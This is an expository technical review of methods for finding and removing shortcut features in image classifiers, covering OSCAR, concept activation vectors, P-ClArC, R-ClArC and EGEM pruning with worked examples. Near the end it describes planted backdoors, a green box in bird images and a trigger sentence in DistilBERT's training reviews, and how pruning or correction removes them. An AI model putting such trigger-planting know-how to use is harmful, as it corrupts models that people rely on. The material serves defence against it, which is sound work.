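Pasting also fails when people cannot see the feature. For example, neural networks can recognise a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR, a statistical test for such cases. OSCAR compares the network under test with one trained for the same task on data balanced for the attribute, such as sex, and another trained to predict the attribute. If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, it should rely on the same image regions as the sex predictor to an extent that the balanced network does not explain.

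The researchers computed a relevance map for every held-out image, mostly with Grad-CAM, a method that measures importance in a late convolutional layer. They divided each map into regions, ranked the regions by mean relevance, and took each region's median rank over all the images. This gives one list of ranks per network. They then used linear regression to predict the ranks of the tested network and the attribute predictor from those of the balanced network, and correlated the prediction errors:

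$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{attribute}})$$

For example, suppose we expect a region around the chin to rank 20th for the tested network and 18th for the sex predictor, based on the balanced network's ranks. If it actually ranks 5th and 3rd, both errors are −15, so the region contributes to a positive correlation. Mapping these contributions shows where the suspected shortcut lies.

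To test significance, the researchers shuffled the regions 10,000 times and checked how often a correlation at least as strong arose by chance. They also resampled the images 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval.

The researchers applied OSCAR to hair colour and gender in face photographs (CelebA), fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans (ADNI). For the faces and X-rays, the tested networks were trained on 10,000 images, with only 25 in each of the two smaller groups. The correlations were 0.85–0.97 for faces, 0.76–0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

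The more convincing result came from adding images to the small groups, up to 2,000 in each. As the training data became more balanced, worst group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. A measure that only picked up similarities between any two networks would probably not follow the strength of the shortcut in this way.

The significance test is probably too lenient, because shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent when they have similar values. For the photographs and X-rays, the ResNet-50 heatmaps have 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The researchers enlarged these heatmaps to the size of the image and then divided them into more than 49 regions, so neighbouring regions share information.

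OSCAR also measures agreement between networks, which does not establish what causes a prediction. Achara and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they reduced the influence of regions linked to the attribute and increased that of regions linked to the task. Worst group accuracy for the ResNet-50 face network rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random places, accuracy averaged 21.1%. This is good evidence that the regions mattered. For chest X-rays, worst group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network but fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another, so the evidence there is weak. They suggest that a fixed set of weights is less useful for X-rays because fluid appears in different places in different patients.

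OSCAR needs attribute labels, enough data to train a balanced network, and images that line up with one another. It therefore suits a known attribute such as sex better than a watermark that SpRAy has just found. Because it summarises the whole test set, it could also miss a shortcut that affects only a few images.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise gender from the hidden activations of the ResNet-50 face networks. It worked almost equally well for the biased network (an AUC of 0.98) and the balanced one (0.97), although the biased network relied much more on the shortcut. This matters for CAVs because it shows that an artifact can be easy to detect in a layer even if the network makes little use of it.

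### Fitting a CAV within one class

Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept. If $a(x)$ are the activations of an image at the chosen layer and *v* is the CAV, the sensitivity of a class score *f* is

$$s(x) = \nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means a small step along *v* raises the score. TCAV, one of the methods in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, reports the share of images with a positive value. A share of one half indicates no consistent effect.

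Fitting a CAV for an artifact requires images with and without it, which the SpRAy clusters can supply. Delzer and Bender explain that both sets should normally come from the same class. If the sets came from different classes, the artifact would appear alongside the true features of its class, and the CAV would represent a mixture of the two.

This effect can be large in the watermark dataset, which has 500 images in each of two classes. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 for class B and 0 for class A, and a second is 1 for images with a watermark and 0 for those without. Of the 500 watermarked images, 490 belong to B, so their average activations are (0.98, 1). The average for the 500 images without a watermark is (0.02, 0). The difference is (0.96, 1), which represents the class almost as much as the watermark. Within class B, the averages are (1, 1) with a watermark and (1, 0) without, so the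 difference is (0, 1), which represents only the watermark.

The drawback is that class B has only ten images without a watermark. If individual activations vary equally in both sets, the variance of the difference between the two averages is proportional to $1/n^+ + 1/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of images with and without the artifact. This variance is about 13 times as large for 490 and 10 images as for 250 and 250. A related problem is that analysts usually compare the concept with a random sample of other images, so the CAV varies with the sample. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Four times as many examples would therefore halve the typical error, but an analyst who needs clean images from one class may not have any more.

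A CAV estimated from one class may also transfer poorly to others, as the collar direction did from photographs of men to photographs of women. Anders and colleagues suspect that this is why their corrections on coloured digits had such varied results.

### Classifier weights and pattern CAVs

Researchers usually obtain a CAV by training a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to separate the activations of the two sets, and then using its weights as the direction. Pahde and colleagues argue that these weights are the wrong direction for a correction, because they combine the units in the way that best detects whether the artifact is present. Correcting the network requires the direction in which the activations change when the artifact appears.

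Their alternative, the *pattern CAV*, predicts the activations from the label instead of the label from the activations. With *q* = 1 for an image with the artifact and *q* = 0 for one without it, the pattern CAV is

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

If a share *p* of the images has the artifact, the covariance is $p(1-p)(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-)$, where $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ are the average activations with and without it. The variance of *q* is $p(1-p)$. The pattern CAV for a yes/no label is therefore just the difference of the two averages:

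$$v = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$$

Two hidden units are enough to show how the methods diverge. Suppose the artifact raises the second unit by 1 on average and leaves the first unchanged, so the mean difference is *d* = (0, 1). Both units also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The pattern CAV is (0, 1). A linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

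$$\Sigma^{-1} d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier's weights point in the direction (−0.8, 1), about 39 degrees away from the artifact's true direction. The first unit contains no information about the artifact, but it shares much of the second unit's noise, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. The standard deviation of the classifier's score falls from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the two sets remains 1. The subtraction therefore makes the classifier better at detecting the artifact, but it also moves the weights away from the artifact's true direction.

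The error can distort the result of a sensitivity test. If the rest of the network uses only the first unit, the gradient of the score is (1, 0) and the artifact has no average effect on the score. The pattern CAV gives a sensitivity of 0, but the classifier weights give −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the artifact lowers the class score. Removing the direction (−0.8, 1) would also change the first unit's activation, which the network may need for the real task.

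Scale causes a similar problem. If one unit's activations become 1,000 times as large, the artifact's effect on that unit and the corresponding entry of the pattern CAV also grow 1,000-fold. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the unit's weight instead shrinks to a thousandth of its size, because the smaller weight now has the same effect on the prediction. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

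The pattern CAV leaves out only variation unrelated to the artifact. It still includes features that tend to accompany the artifact, such as uncovered ears when the artifact is a shirt collar.

### How well pattern CAVs work

Pahde and colleagues measured the true direction by making pairs of images that differed only in the artifact and subtracting one image's activations from the other's. They used the skin images with timestamps, computer-generated birds, and X-rays of children's hands, where they had brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. On all three datasets, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The weights were better at separating images with the artifact from those without it, as expected from the two-unit example.

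This comparison somewhat favours the pattern CAV. When researchers add an artifact to randomly chosen images of a class, the difference between the averages estimates the average change in the pairs, so the two should agree. Images with natural artifacts also differ from the others in other ways, so agreement is less certain.

Experiments on the bird images tested whether the choice of method affects conclusions about a network. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all the other parts were random, so a successful network had to use the defining part. The TCAV score was as far from neutral as possible in all three networks when computed with pattern CAVs, but classifier weights understated the network's dependence on that part in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0. All the methods gave a perfect score for ResNet-18, where the sensitivity was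 spread over the whole image.

The researchers then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the CAV (right-reason ClArC). The table gives accuracy when every test image contains the artifact. The third column shows the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Classifier weights | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
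| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

Pattern CAVs gave the best result in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet-18 with brightness, where the researchers suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact's direction. With pattern CAVs, accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% for ResNet-18 with timestamps and from 79% to 74% for EfficientNet-B0 with brightness, but by no more than two points in the other four cases.

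For real bandages, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which had not relied much on the bandages. The evidence for pattern CAVs is therefore strong for planted artifacts but less settled for natural ones. Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether an image contains the artifact, for example to label more images.

### Choosing the layer

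A CAV is a single direction, so it works best in a layer where the artifact changes the activations in roughly the same way in every image. Anders and colleagues compared an intermediate and a deep layer of VGG-16 by drawing relevance maps for the CAVs:

| Artifact | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop lid | Clear outline of the lid | Mainly its corners |
| Mannequin head | Head and garment | Almost only the head |
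| Men's upper bodies | Diffuse | Only the upper bodies |

CAVs for simple artifacts in a fixed position thus worked better at the earlier layer, while those for artifacts that vary in position and shape needed the deeper one. This fits the separability scores, but the best layer for finding a cluster is not always the best for fitting a CAV. For example, the laptop cluster separated most clearly at the input, but its CAV seemed to work best at the intermediate layer.

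An analyst should therefore fit a CAV at several layers and compare them. At each layer, adding the CAV should raise the score of the artifact's class, and the relevance map should highlight the artifact and little else. If the analyst can paste the artifact into images, the resulting average change in activations is a better standard.

The analyst also has to decide whether to keep spatial positions. A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid has 100,352 activations per image. Delzer and Bender describe an option that keeps only the maximum or the mean of each channel, which leaves 512 values. They presume its purpose is to reduce noise. Pooling should help with an artifact whose position varies between images, such as a bandage, but it discards the position that makes a border or a corner watermark distinctive.

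### Artifacts that occur with other features

No choice of layer helps if the images do not separate the artifact from other features, as with the rounded corners that always occur with the same person and blue stole. The relevance maps for the CAV highlighted the corners at both layers, which seemed to confirm that it represented them. When Anders and colleagues removed the CAV at the intermediate layer, the corners lost relevance. When they removed it at the deep layer, mainly the stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some. The CAV represented both features, which the relevance maps had not shown.

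An artifact can also vary too much for one direction to represent it. The coloured pattern on ocarinas differs from picture to picture, and retraining with its CAV failed to reduce the relevance of the whole pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that this variety, or a poor choice of example images, may have been the reason.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate CAVs for features that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of faces. They fit the CAVs jointly and add a penalty for directions that are not at right angles:

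$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the error of the ordinary pattern CAVs. Each row of *C* is one CAV, scaled to length 1, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between the CAVs. The penalty is zero when every CAV is at right angles to all the others. If α is too large, the CAVs become perpendicular but no longer represent the concepts. An analyst can also give more weight to particular pairs, such as collars and ears, and leave the other pairs mostly unchanged.

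The researchers tested the method on images of faces with 40 labelled attributes and on generated images of birds, where 70% of the birds with a given beak had a matching tail. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were almost perpendicular to each other and could still separate images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Removing a shortcut with the new CAVs also affected correlated concepts less.

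However, good separation is weak evidence that a CAV points in the right direction. In the two-unit example, (−0.8, 1) separates the images better than the correct direction does. The true directions for beards and moustaches may not be perpendicular, since a network could use some of the same units for both.

The method also needs labels for both features and some images in which they occur apart. For the rounded corners and the blue stole, the two sets of labels would be identical, and so would the two pattern CAVs. The analyst could not tell from those photographs which part of the direction belongs to the corners, and would need new images. For example, the analyst could add rounded corners to pictures of other stoles and compute the average change in activations. A mannequin's head is much harder to add or remove convincingly, so the analyst may have to collect photographs of stoles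 on mannequins without heads.

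## Suppressing an artifact without retraining

Once the analyst has a CAV for an artifact, the quickest correction is to remove that direction from the network's activations. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) does this by adding one layer, and it leaves the trained weights unchanged. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), full retraining is often infeasible when developers repeatedly test and correct a model. P-ClArC needs no training beyond fitting the CAV, but this also means the network cannot learn other features to replace the artifact.

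### The projection

Let *x* be an image's activations at the chosen layer, *v* the CAV scaled to length 1, and *z* the mean activations of clean images. The number $v^\top x$ measures how far the activations extend along *v*. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along *v* as the average clean image, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write this as a minimisation with a constraint, where *p* stands for the corrected activations:

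$$\min_p\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - x\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top(p - z) = 0$$

The shortest way to change the value along *v* is to move along *v* itself, so $p = x - \lambda v$ for some number λ. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = v^\top(x - z)$, because $v^\top v = 1$. The correction is therefore

$$h(x) = x - vv^\top(x - z) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

The first term on the right removes everything along *v*, and the second puts back the clean average. (One passage in Anders and colleagues has a minus sign before the last term. The plus sign is correct, since with a minus even an average clean image would change.)

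For several artifacts, the CAVs become the columns of a matrix *V*, and *z* is the mean of images that contain none of the artifacts:

$$h(x) = x - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(x - z)$$

The inverse accounts for CAVs that overlap.

If the next step in the network is a linear score $w^\top x + b$, a developer can build the correction into its weights and bias. The new weights are $w' = (I - vv^\top)w$ and the new bias is $b' = b + (w^\top v)(v^\top z)$.

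P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network needs is orthogonal to *v*. If so, clean images all have about the same value along *v*, and *h* hardly changes them. If a useful feature lies partly along *v*, P-ClArC erases that part of it in every image, with or without the artifact.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network adds the activations of two units to get the score $x_1 + x_2$, and answers class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The first unit responds to the object and the second to a watermark that accompanied class A in the training data. The clean images of class A have average activations *z* = (1, 0). The table gives the scores before and after correction with the right direction, (0, 1), and with a tilted one, (0.6, 0.8).

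| Image | Activations | Uncorrected | *v* = (0, 1) | *v* = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, watermark | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| B, clean | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0.68 |
| B, watermark | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 0.32 |

The uncorrected network gets the watermarked B image wrong. With the right direction, P-ClArC sets the second unit to 0, which moves this image from (−1, 3) to (−1, 0) and lowers its score from 2 to −1. The clean images do not move.

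The tilted direction is about 37 degrees off. The clean B image has a value of −0.6 along it, compared with 0.6 for *z*, so P-ClArC adds 1.2*v* = (0.72, 0.96). This moves the image to (−0.28, 0.96), where it scores 0.68, so the network now misclassifies an image it got right before the correction. It still misclassifies the watermarked B image too, so it now answers A for all four images.

The choice of *z* contributes to this because *z* comes from class A, so the projection pulls class B images towards class A along the part of *v* that represents the object. If *z* were (0, 0), the average of the clean images in both classes, the tilted correction would classify both clean images correctly, with scores of 0.16 and −0.16. It would also fix the error on the watermarked B image but introduce one on the watermarked A image, which would score −0.20.

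### Digits, stoles and bandages

On the coloured digits, P-ClArC helped with the estimated CAVs, but with random directions it greatly reduced accuracy, even on untinted images. Anders and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary projection. However, a colour image of a digit has more than 2,000 input values, so removing one random direction of length 1 should hardly change it. The random vectors may have been longer than 1, in which case the control is weak evidence that the real CAVs were accurate.

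In the test on the ImageNet class "stole", adding the mannequin-head CAV at layer 4 lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48. P-ClArC raised it to 0.87 and returned the score for "stole" to its original value. This is weak evidence for P-ClArC, because the correction removes the same direction that the test added.

The scores on unaltered images are more informative. For both "stole" and "laptop", P-ClArC changed the average scores by at most 0.03 and had almost no effect on accuracy over 100 classes, so removing one direction did little general harm. The heatmaps also suggest some benefit on natural images. In pictures of swimming trunks, a correction at a deep layer reduced the relevance of the men's upper bodies and increased that of the trunks.

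The results for bandages in the ISIC 2019 skin images were similar. Adding the CAV at an intermediate layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. These averages come mostly from images the network had trained on, and the test has the same circularity. In heatmaps of three unaltered photographs with bandages, the correction at the intermediate layer often reduced the relevance of the mole as well as the bandage. At a deep layer, it moved relevance from the bandage to the mole, as a doctor would want.

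### Shirt collars

P-ClArC was less successful on the Adience faces, where the CAV for shirt collars also represented uncovered ears. The network originally gave "female" an average probability of 0.49. Adding the CAV at a deep layer reduced this to 0.06, and P-ClArC then raised it to 0.60. P-ClArC overshot the original value, probably because it removed other features that the network associates with men.

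Anders and colleagues also counted how many answers changed on the unaltered test photographs, a measure that does not depend on adding the CAV. At the deep layer, P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the mistakes on men and 3.1% on women. It also turned 0.4% of the correct answers for men and 0.9% for women into mistakes. Overall accuracy fell because the network was already right about 94% of the time, so these smaller percentages represent more photographs.

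If the network was equally accurate for both sexes, P-ClArC would fix about five answers and break four per 1,000 photographs of men, and fix about two and break eight per 1,000 photographs of women. The correction was meant to treat women with collars more fairly, but women as a whole probably did worse. The count doesn't separate out women with collars, for whom the effect might have been better.

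The share of corrected mistakes is also a poor guide to whether the CAV is right, because almost any disturbance will flip some uncertain answers. P-ClArC corrected the largest share of mistakes on men, 15.7%, at the input layer, where adding the CAV had made "male" *less* likely.

Anders and colleagues don't expect P-ClArC to improve a network's performance on new data, because the weights cannot adapt. They suggest using it to estimate how well the network would do without the artifact. That estimate is fair only if the projection leaves the useful features intact.

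### Damage to clean images

Bareeva and colleagues tested the assumption that clean images all have nearly the same value along the CAV. They measured the activations of 500 random clean skin images along the CAV for a bright reflection from the camera's light. The values varied considerably. Some were high because the photographs showed pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. P-ClArC would suppress these features along with the reflections.

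Erogullari and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy, often called *collateral damage*, in a network that recognises blond hair. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the timestamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. P-ClArC, using an ordinary pattern CAV for the timestamp, slightly improved accuracy on timestamped test images but greatly reduced it on clean ones. A heatmap for the CAV highlighted the box as well as the timestamp.

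P-ClArC did well on both test sets when its CAV was perpendicular to those for the other concepts. Blond hair was one of those concepts, which may explain much of the improvement. Almost every timestamped photograph showed a blond person, so an ordinary CAV fitted across both classes would have pointed partly towards blond hair. This method needs labels for the other concepts, which an analyst who has just found a cluster with SpRAy may not have.

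### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues introduced Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The network first processes the image normally. A function *r*(*x*) then returns a list of artifacts to suppress, and the network reruns the later layers with the projection for those artifacts. If the list is empty, the network keeps its original prediction.

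They tested two conditions and their combination:

- **Class condition.** Suppress an artifact if the network predicts a class associated with it. A horse detector might use the striped hurdles in show-jumping pictures as a shortcut, but stripes are a proper feature of zebras. With this condition, the network can keep using stripes when it predicts "zebra".
- **Artifact condition.** Suppress an artifact if a linear classifier detects it in the activations.
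- **Both.** Suppress an artifact only if the network predicts an associated class and the classifier detects the artifact.

They also suggest checking whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction, whether the prediction belongs to a cluster that someone has judged undesirable, or whether an expert asks for a correction. They did not test these checks.

In the two-dimensional example, the class condition would apply the projection only to images that the network classifies as A. The clean B image would therefore keep its score of −1 even with the tilted direction. The watermarked B image would still move from 2 to 0.32 and still be classified as A, because the condition limits which images are projected but does not correct the direction.

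The main test used the ISIC skin images and three natural artifacts: bandages, marks from a skin marker and reflections. The researchers corrected the networks after the last convolutional layer. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on a version of the test set with a reflection added to every image.

| Correction | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, reflection | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
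|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 20.1% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| P-ClArC | 63.8% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 45.1% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| R-ClArC, class | 78.2% | 47.7% | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
| R-ClArC, artifact | 79.2% | 27.6% | 83.0% | 46.2% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
| R-ClArC, both | 79.2% | 27.4% | 83.0% | 50.3% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points, far more than one would expect from the ImageNet results. One likely reason is that it removed three directions at once. R-ClArC avoided most of this loss. The class condition worked better on images with reflections, raising accuracy by 8 to 28 points.

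P-ClArC damaged EfficientNet-B0 more than the 51.5% accuracy suggests. The network's F1 score on clean images was only 8.5%. This score combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A network that always predicts the same one of eight classes would have an average F1 score of 8.5% if that class made up 51.5% of the images. P-ClArC therefore probably caused the network to classify almost every lesion, including the cancers, as a common mole, the largest class.

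These experiments also used better CAVs than an analyst would normally have. The researchers added each artifact to clean photographs and fitted the CAVs to the resulting pairs of images. For bandages in EfficientNet-B0, this CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the true change in activations. A CAV fitted to the natural images was almost unrelated to that change, with a similarity of −0.08.

### Ten artifacts at once

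The researchers also trained networks on computer-generated birds in ten classes. They added as many as ten kinds of background object to half of the class 0 images, so that the networks could use the objects as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the added objects.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.8% / 97.0% | 4.6% / 100% | 91.8% / 97.0% |
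| ResNet-18 | 93.3% / 100% | 3.6% / 100% | 93.3% / 100% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% / 97.0% | 10.7% / 0% | 83.4% / 1.5% |

After P-ClArC, all three networks seem to have produced nearly the same output for every bird. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 predicted class 0, the class with the artifacts. The ten directions evidently contained much of the information that separates the classes. In EfficientNet-B0, for example, the CAV for one object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the average direction of class 2.

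R-ClArC kept accuracy on clean images high, but this does not show that it removed the shortcut. All the test images with added objects belong to class 0, so a network that still used the objects would classify these images correctly. In EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC changed the answers for these images, and nearly all became wrong. A better test would put the objects behind birds from the other nine classes.

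For a clearer test, the researchers created a backdoor by adding a green box to a third of the images in one of two bird classes and relabelling those images as the other class. ResNet-18 then classified only 12.1% of the test images with the box correctly. R-ClArC with the artifact condition raised this to 97.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. In the other two networks, no version of the correction improved accuracy on images with the box.

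### When the condition misfires

A condition can trigger the correction on a clean image or fail to trigger it on an image with the artifact. The class condition triggers it on clean images whenever the network predicts an associated class. In the backdoor experiment, the network had to predict the box's class for half of the birds, so the condition did not spare those birds from the correction. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell to 40.1%, the same as with P-ClArC.

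The artifact condition depends on its detectors. On held-out images, these were 88.6–97.5% accurate for objects behind the birds and 91.8–100% accurate for artifacts in skin images. Their errors add up when there are many detectors. If ten detectors each wrongly fired on 5% of clean images, independently of one another, about 40% of clean images would lose at least one direction. With the ten kinds of object, the artifact condition alone reduced VGG-16's clean accuracy from 91.8% to 87.6%. Also requiring an associated class restored it to 91.8%.

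Missed artifacts explain why P-ClArC did better than R-ClArC on the reflections in VGG-16. Every image in that test had a reflection, so correcting all of them, as P-ClArC does, was appropriate. P-ClArC reduced the share of relevance on the reflection from 46.3% to 21.1%, while R-ClArC with the artifact condition reduced it only to 38.6%. The detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, so it probably missed more reflections when the researchers pasted them onto new images. In ResNet-18, accuracy with the artifact condition was lower than without any correction (46.2% compared with 50.1%), although Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently did better than the uncorrected networks.

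Missing an artifact leaves the shortcut in place, while correcting a clean image risks a new mistake. Which error is worse depends on the use. In skin diagnosis, for instance, a missed bandage could lead the model to classify a melanoma as harmless, so a developer might accept more unnecessary corrections.

### Correcting a model without finding the artifact

P-ClArC and R-ClArC both need examples of the artifact. A user who downloads a trained network may have only a few hundred images of their own, none of which contain the artifact. SpRAy then cannot reveal the shortcut, and every heatmap may look reasonable. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposes *explanation-guided exposure minimisation* (EGEM) for this situation. EGEM preserves the behaviour that the user has checked and weakens the network's response to everything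 else.

The method works on the weights between two layers. With the basic LRP rule, the relevance that unit *i* receives from unit *j* has the form $a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i* and $d_j$ contains the remaining factors. EGEM treats $d_j$ as fixed and replaces each old weight by the *w* that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i w d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j)^2 + \lambda (w d_j)^2\big]$$

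The average is over the checked images. The first term keeps their relevance close to what it was. The second penalises any response to unit *i*, even if the unit was never active on those images. Let $m_i$ be the mean squared activation of unit *i* on the checked images. Setting the derivative to zero, and assuming that $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, gives

$$w = w_{ij}^{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{m_i}{m_i + \lambda}$$

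For example, let λ be 0.1. If a unit that detects horses has a mean squared activation of 4 on the checked images, its weights keep 98% of their size. If a unit that detects source tags has a mean squared activation of 0.01, its weights keep 9%. If a unit is never active on these images, its weights become zero.

One unit may respond to both horses and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, works with directions instead of single units. It uses principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions $U_k$ in the activations of the checked images, then scales each one separately:

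$$a \leftarrow \bar a + \sum_k c_k U_k U_k^\top (a - \bar a), \qquad c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean activation and $h_k = U_k^\top(a - \bar a)$ is an image's position along direction *k*. P-ClArC has the same form, since $h(x) = z + (I - vv^\top)(x - z)$. It multiplies the deviation from the clean mean by 0 along *v* and by 1 in every perpendicular direction. PCA-EGEM isn't given *v*, so it shrinks every direction in which the checked images vary little.

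Without examples of the artifact, the user also cannot measure which λ works best. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that keeps accuracy on held-out clean images within a set margin of the model's original accuracy. They recommend a margin of 1–5%.

### How well pruning works

Linhardt and colleagues mostly used 700 correctly classified clean images per class and a margin of 5%. They then tested the networks with the artifact in every image:

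- **Digits.** The original network had learned to use a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70% of the eights, and the mark cost it about 30% of its accuracy. PCA-EGEM almost eliminated this loss.
- **Skin images.** PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on images with coloured patches by more than ten percentage points, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Some of the shortcut remained.
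- **Cartons.** The network had to distinguish cartons from crates, packets or envelopes when every image had a watermark. PCA-EGEM did best for crates and packets, and ordinary retraining on the clean images did best for envelopes.
- **Mountain bikes.** No method improved accuracy on images with a grey frame, probably because the frame had little effect on the original network.

In the skin images, retraining on clean data improved accuracy on clean images but left the shortcut almost unchanged. When the artifact is absent from the training data, training does little to reduce the network's reliance on it. Retraining on the small dataset could also introduce new shortcuts. Pruning avoids this risk because it can only weaken what the network already uses.

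PCA-EGEM also worked on text. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to 25% of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning with 2,000 clean reviews raised this to 88.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%. The model did not learn the shortcut when the researchers left out "unrefined", which it splits into pieces that include "fine". The shortcut apparently built on an existing association between "fine" and praise.

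The greatest risk is that PCA-EGEM will prune a useful feature because it is rare in the checked images. With very few images, accuracy on clean data tended to fall for this reason. Linhardt and colleagues saw a related effect when they pruned a network that recognises blond hair, using 400 photographs in which most of the relevance was on the hair. The network then found more blond men and more blond people wearing neckties, many of whom it had previously missed. But it found fewer blond people in hats or in blurry photographs, where the hair is hard to see and the network had relied on weaker clues.

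The method also depends on the checked images being free of the artifact. If some contain a watermark that the user overlooked, the activations will vary along the watermark's direction, and PCA-EGEM will tend to preserve it. It is therefore still worth searching the available images with SpRAy first.

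## Retraining a model to ignore an artifact

The simplest way to retrain a model without a shortcut is to delete the images that contain the artifact and train again, but this also throws away everything else in those images. In the example with 1,000 images and a watermark on 2% of class A and 98% of class B, deletion would leave 490 images of A and 10 of B. Anders and colleagues note that if most images contain the artifact, a developer can instead delete those without it. Here that would leave 10 of A and 490 of B, which is no better. Training a large network from scratch can also be very expensive.

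Deleting the images that contain an artifact does less harm when many images of the affected class lack it. In the ISIC skin images, coloured bandage patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained one network on all the images and another without the images that had patches. On test images without patches, the AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.87 for the first network and 0.88 for the second. Deletion did no harm on those images, but the test does not show how the second network would classify a malignant lesion next to a patch. That network saw no patches in training, so it had no chance to learn to ignore them.

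### Adding the artifact to every class

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) keeps all the images and adds the artifact to more of them. If a watermark is equally common in every class, it no longer helps predict the class, and further training should reduce the network's reliance on it. Unlike P-ClArC, A-ClArC lets the network adjust its weights and rely more on other features.

The developer can paste the artifact into the pixels or add it to the activations of a hidden layer. For a hidden layer, Anders and colleagues use

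$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z^+$$

where *x* stands for an image's activations, *v* is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $z^+$ is the mean activation of images with the artifact. This is the P-ClArC projection with a different reference point, so it gives an image the value along *v* that is typical of images with the artifact. A-ClArC applies it to training images chosen at random from all classes and keeps their labels. The developer freezes the layers up to and including the one with the CAV, because training them would change what the direction represents, and trains only the later layers.

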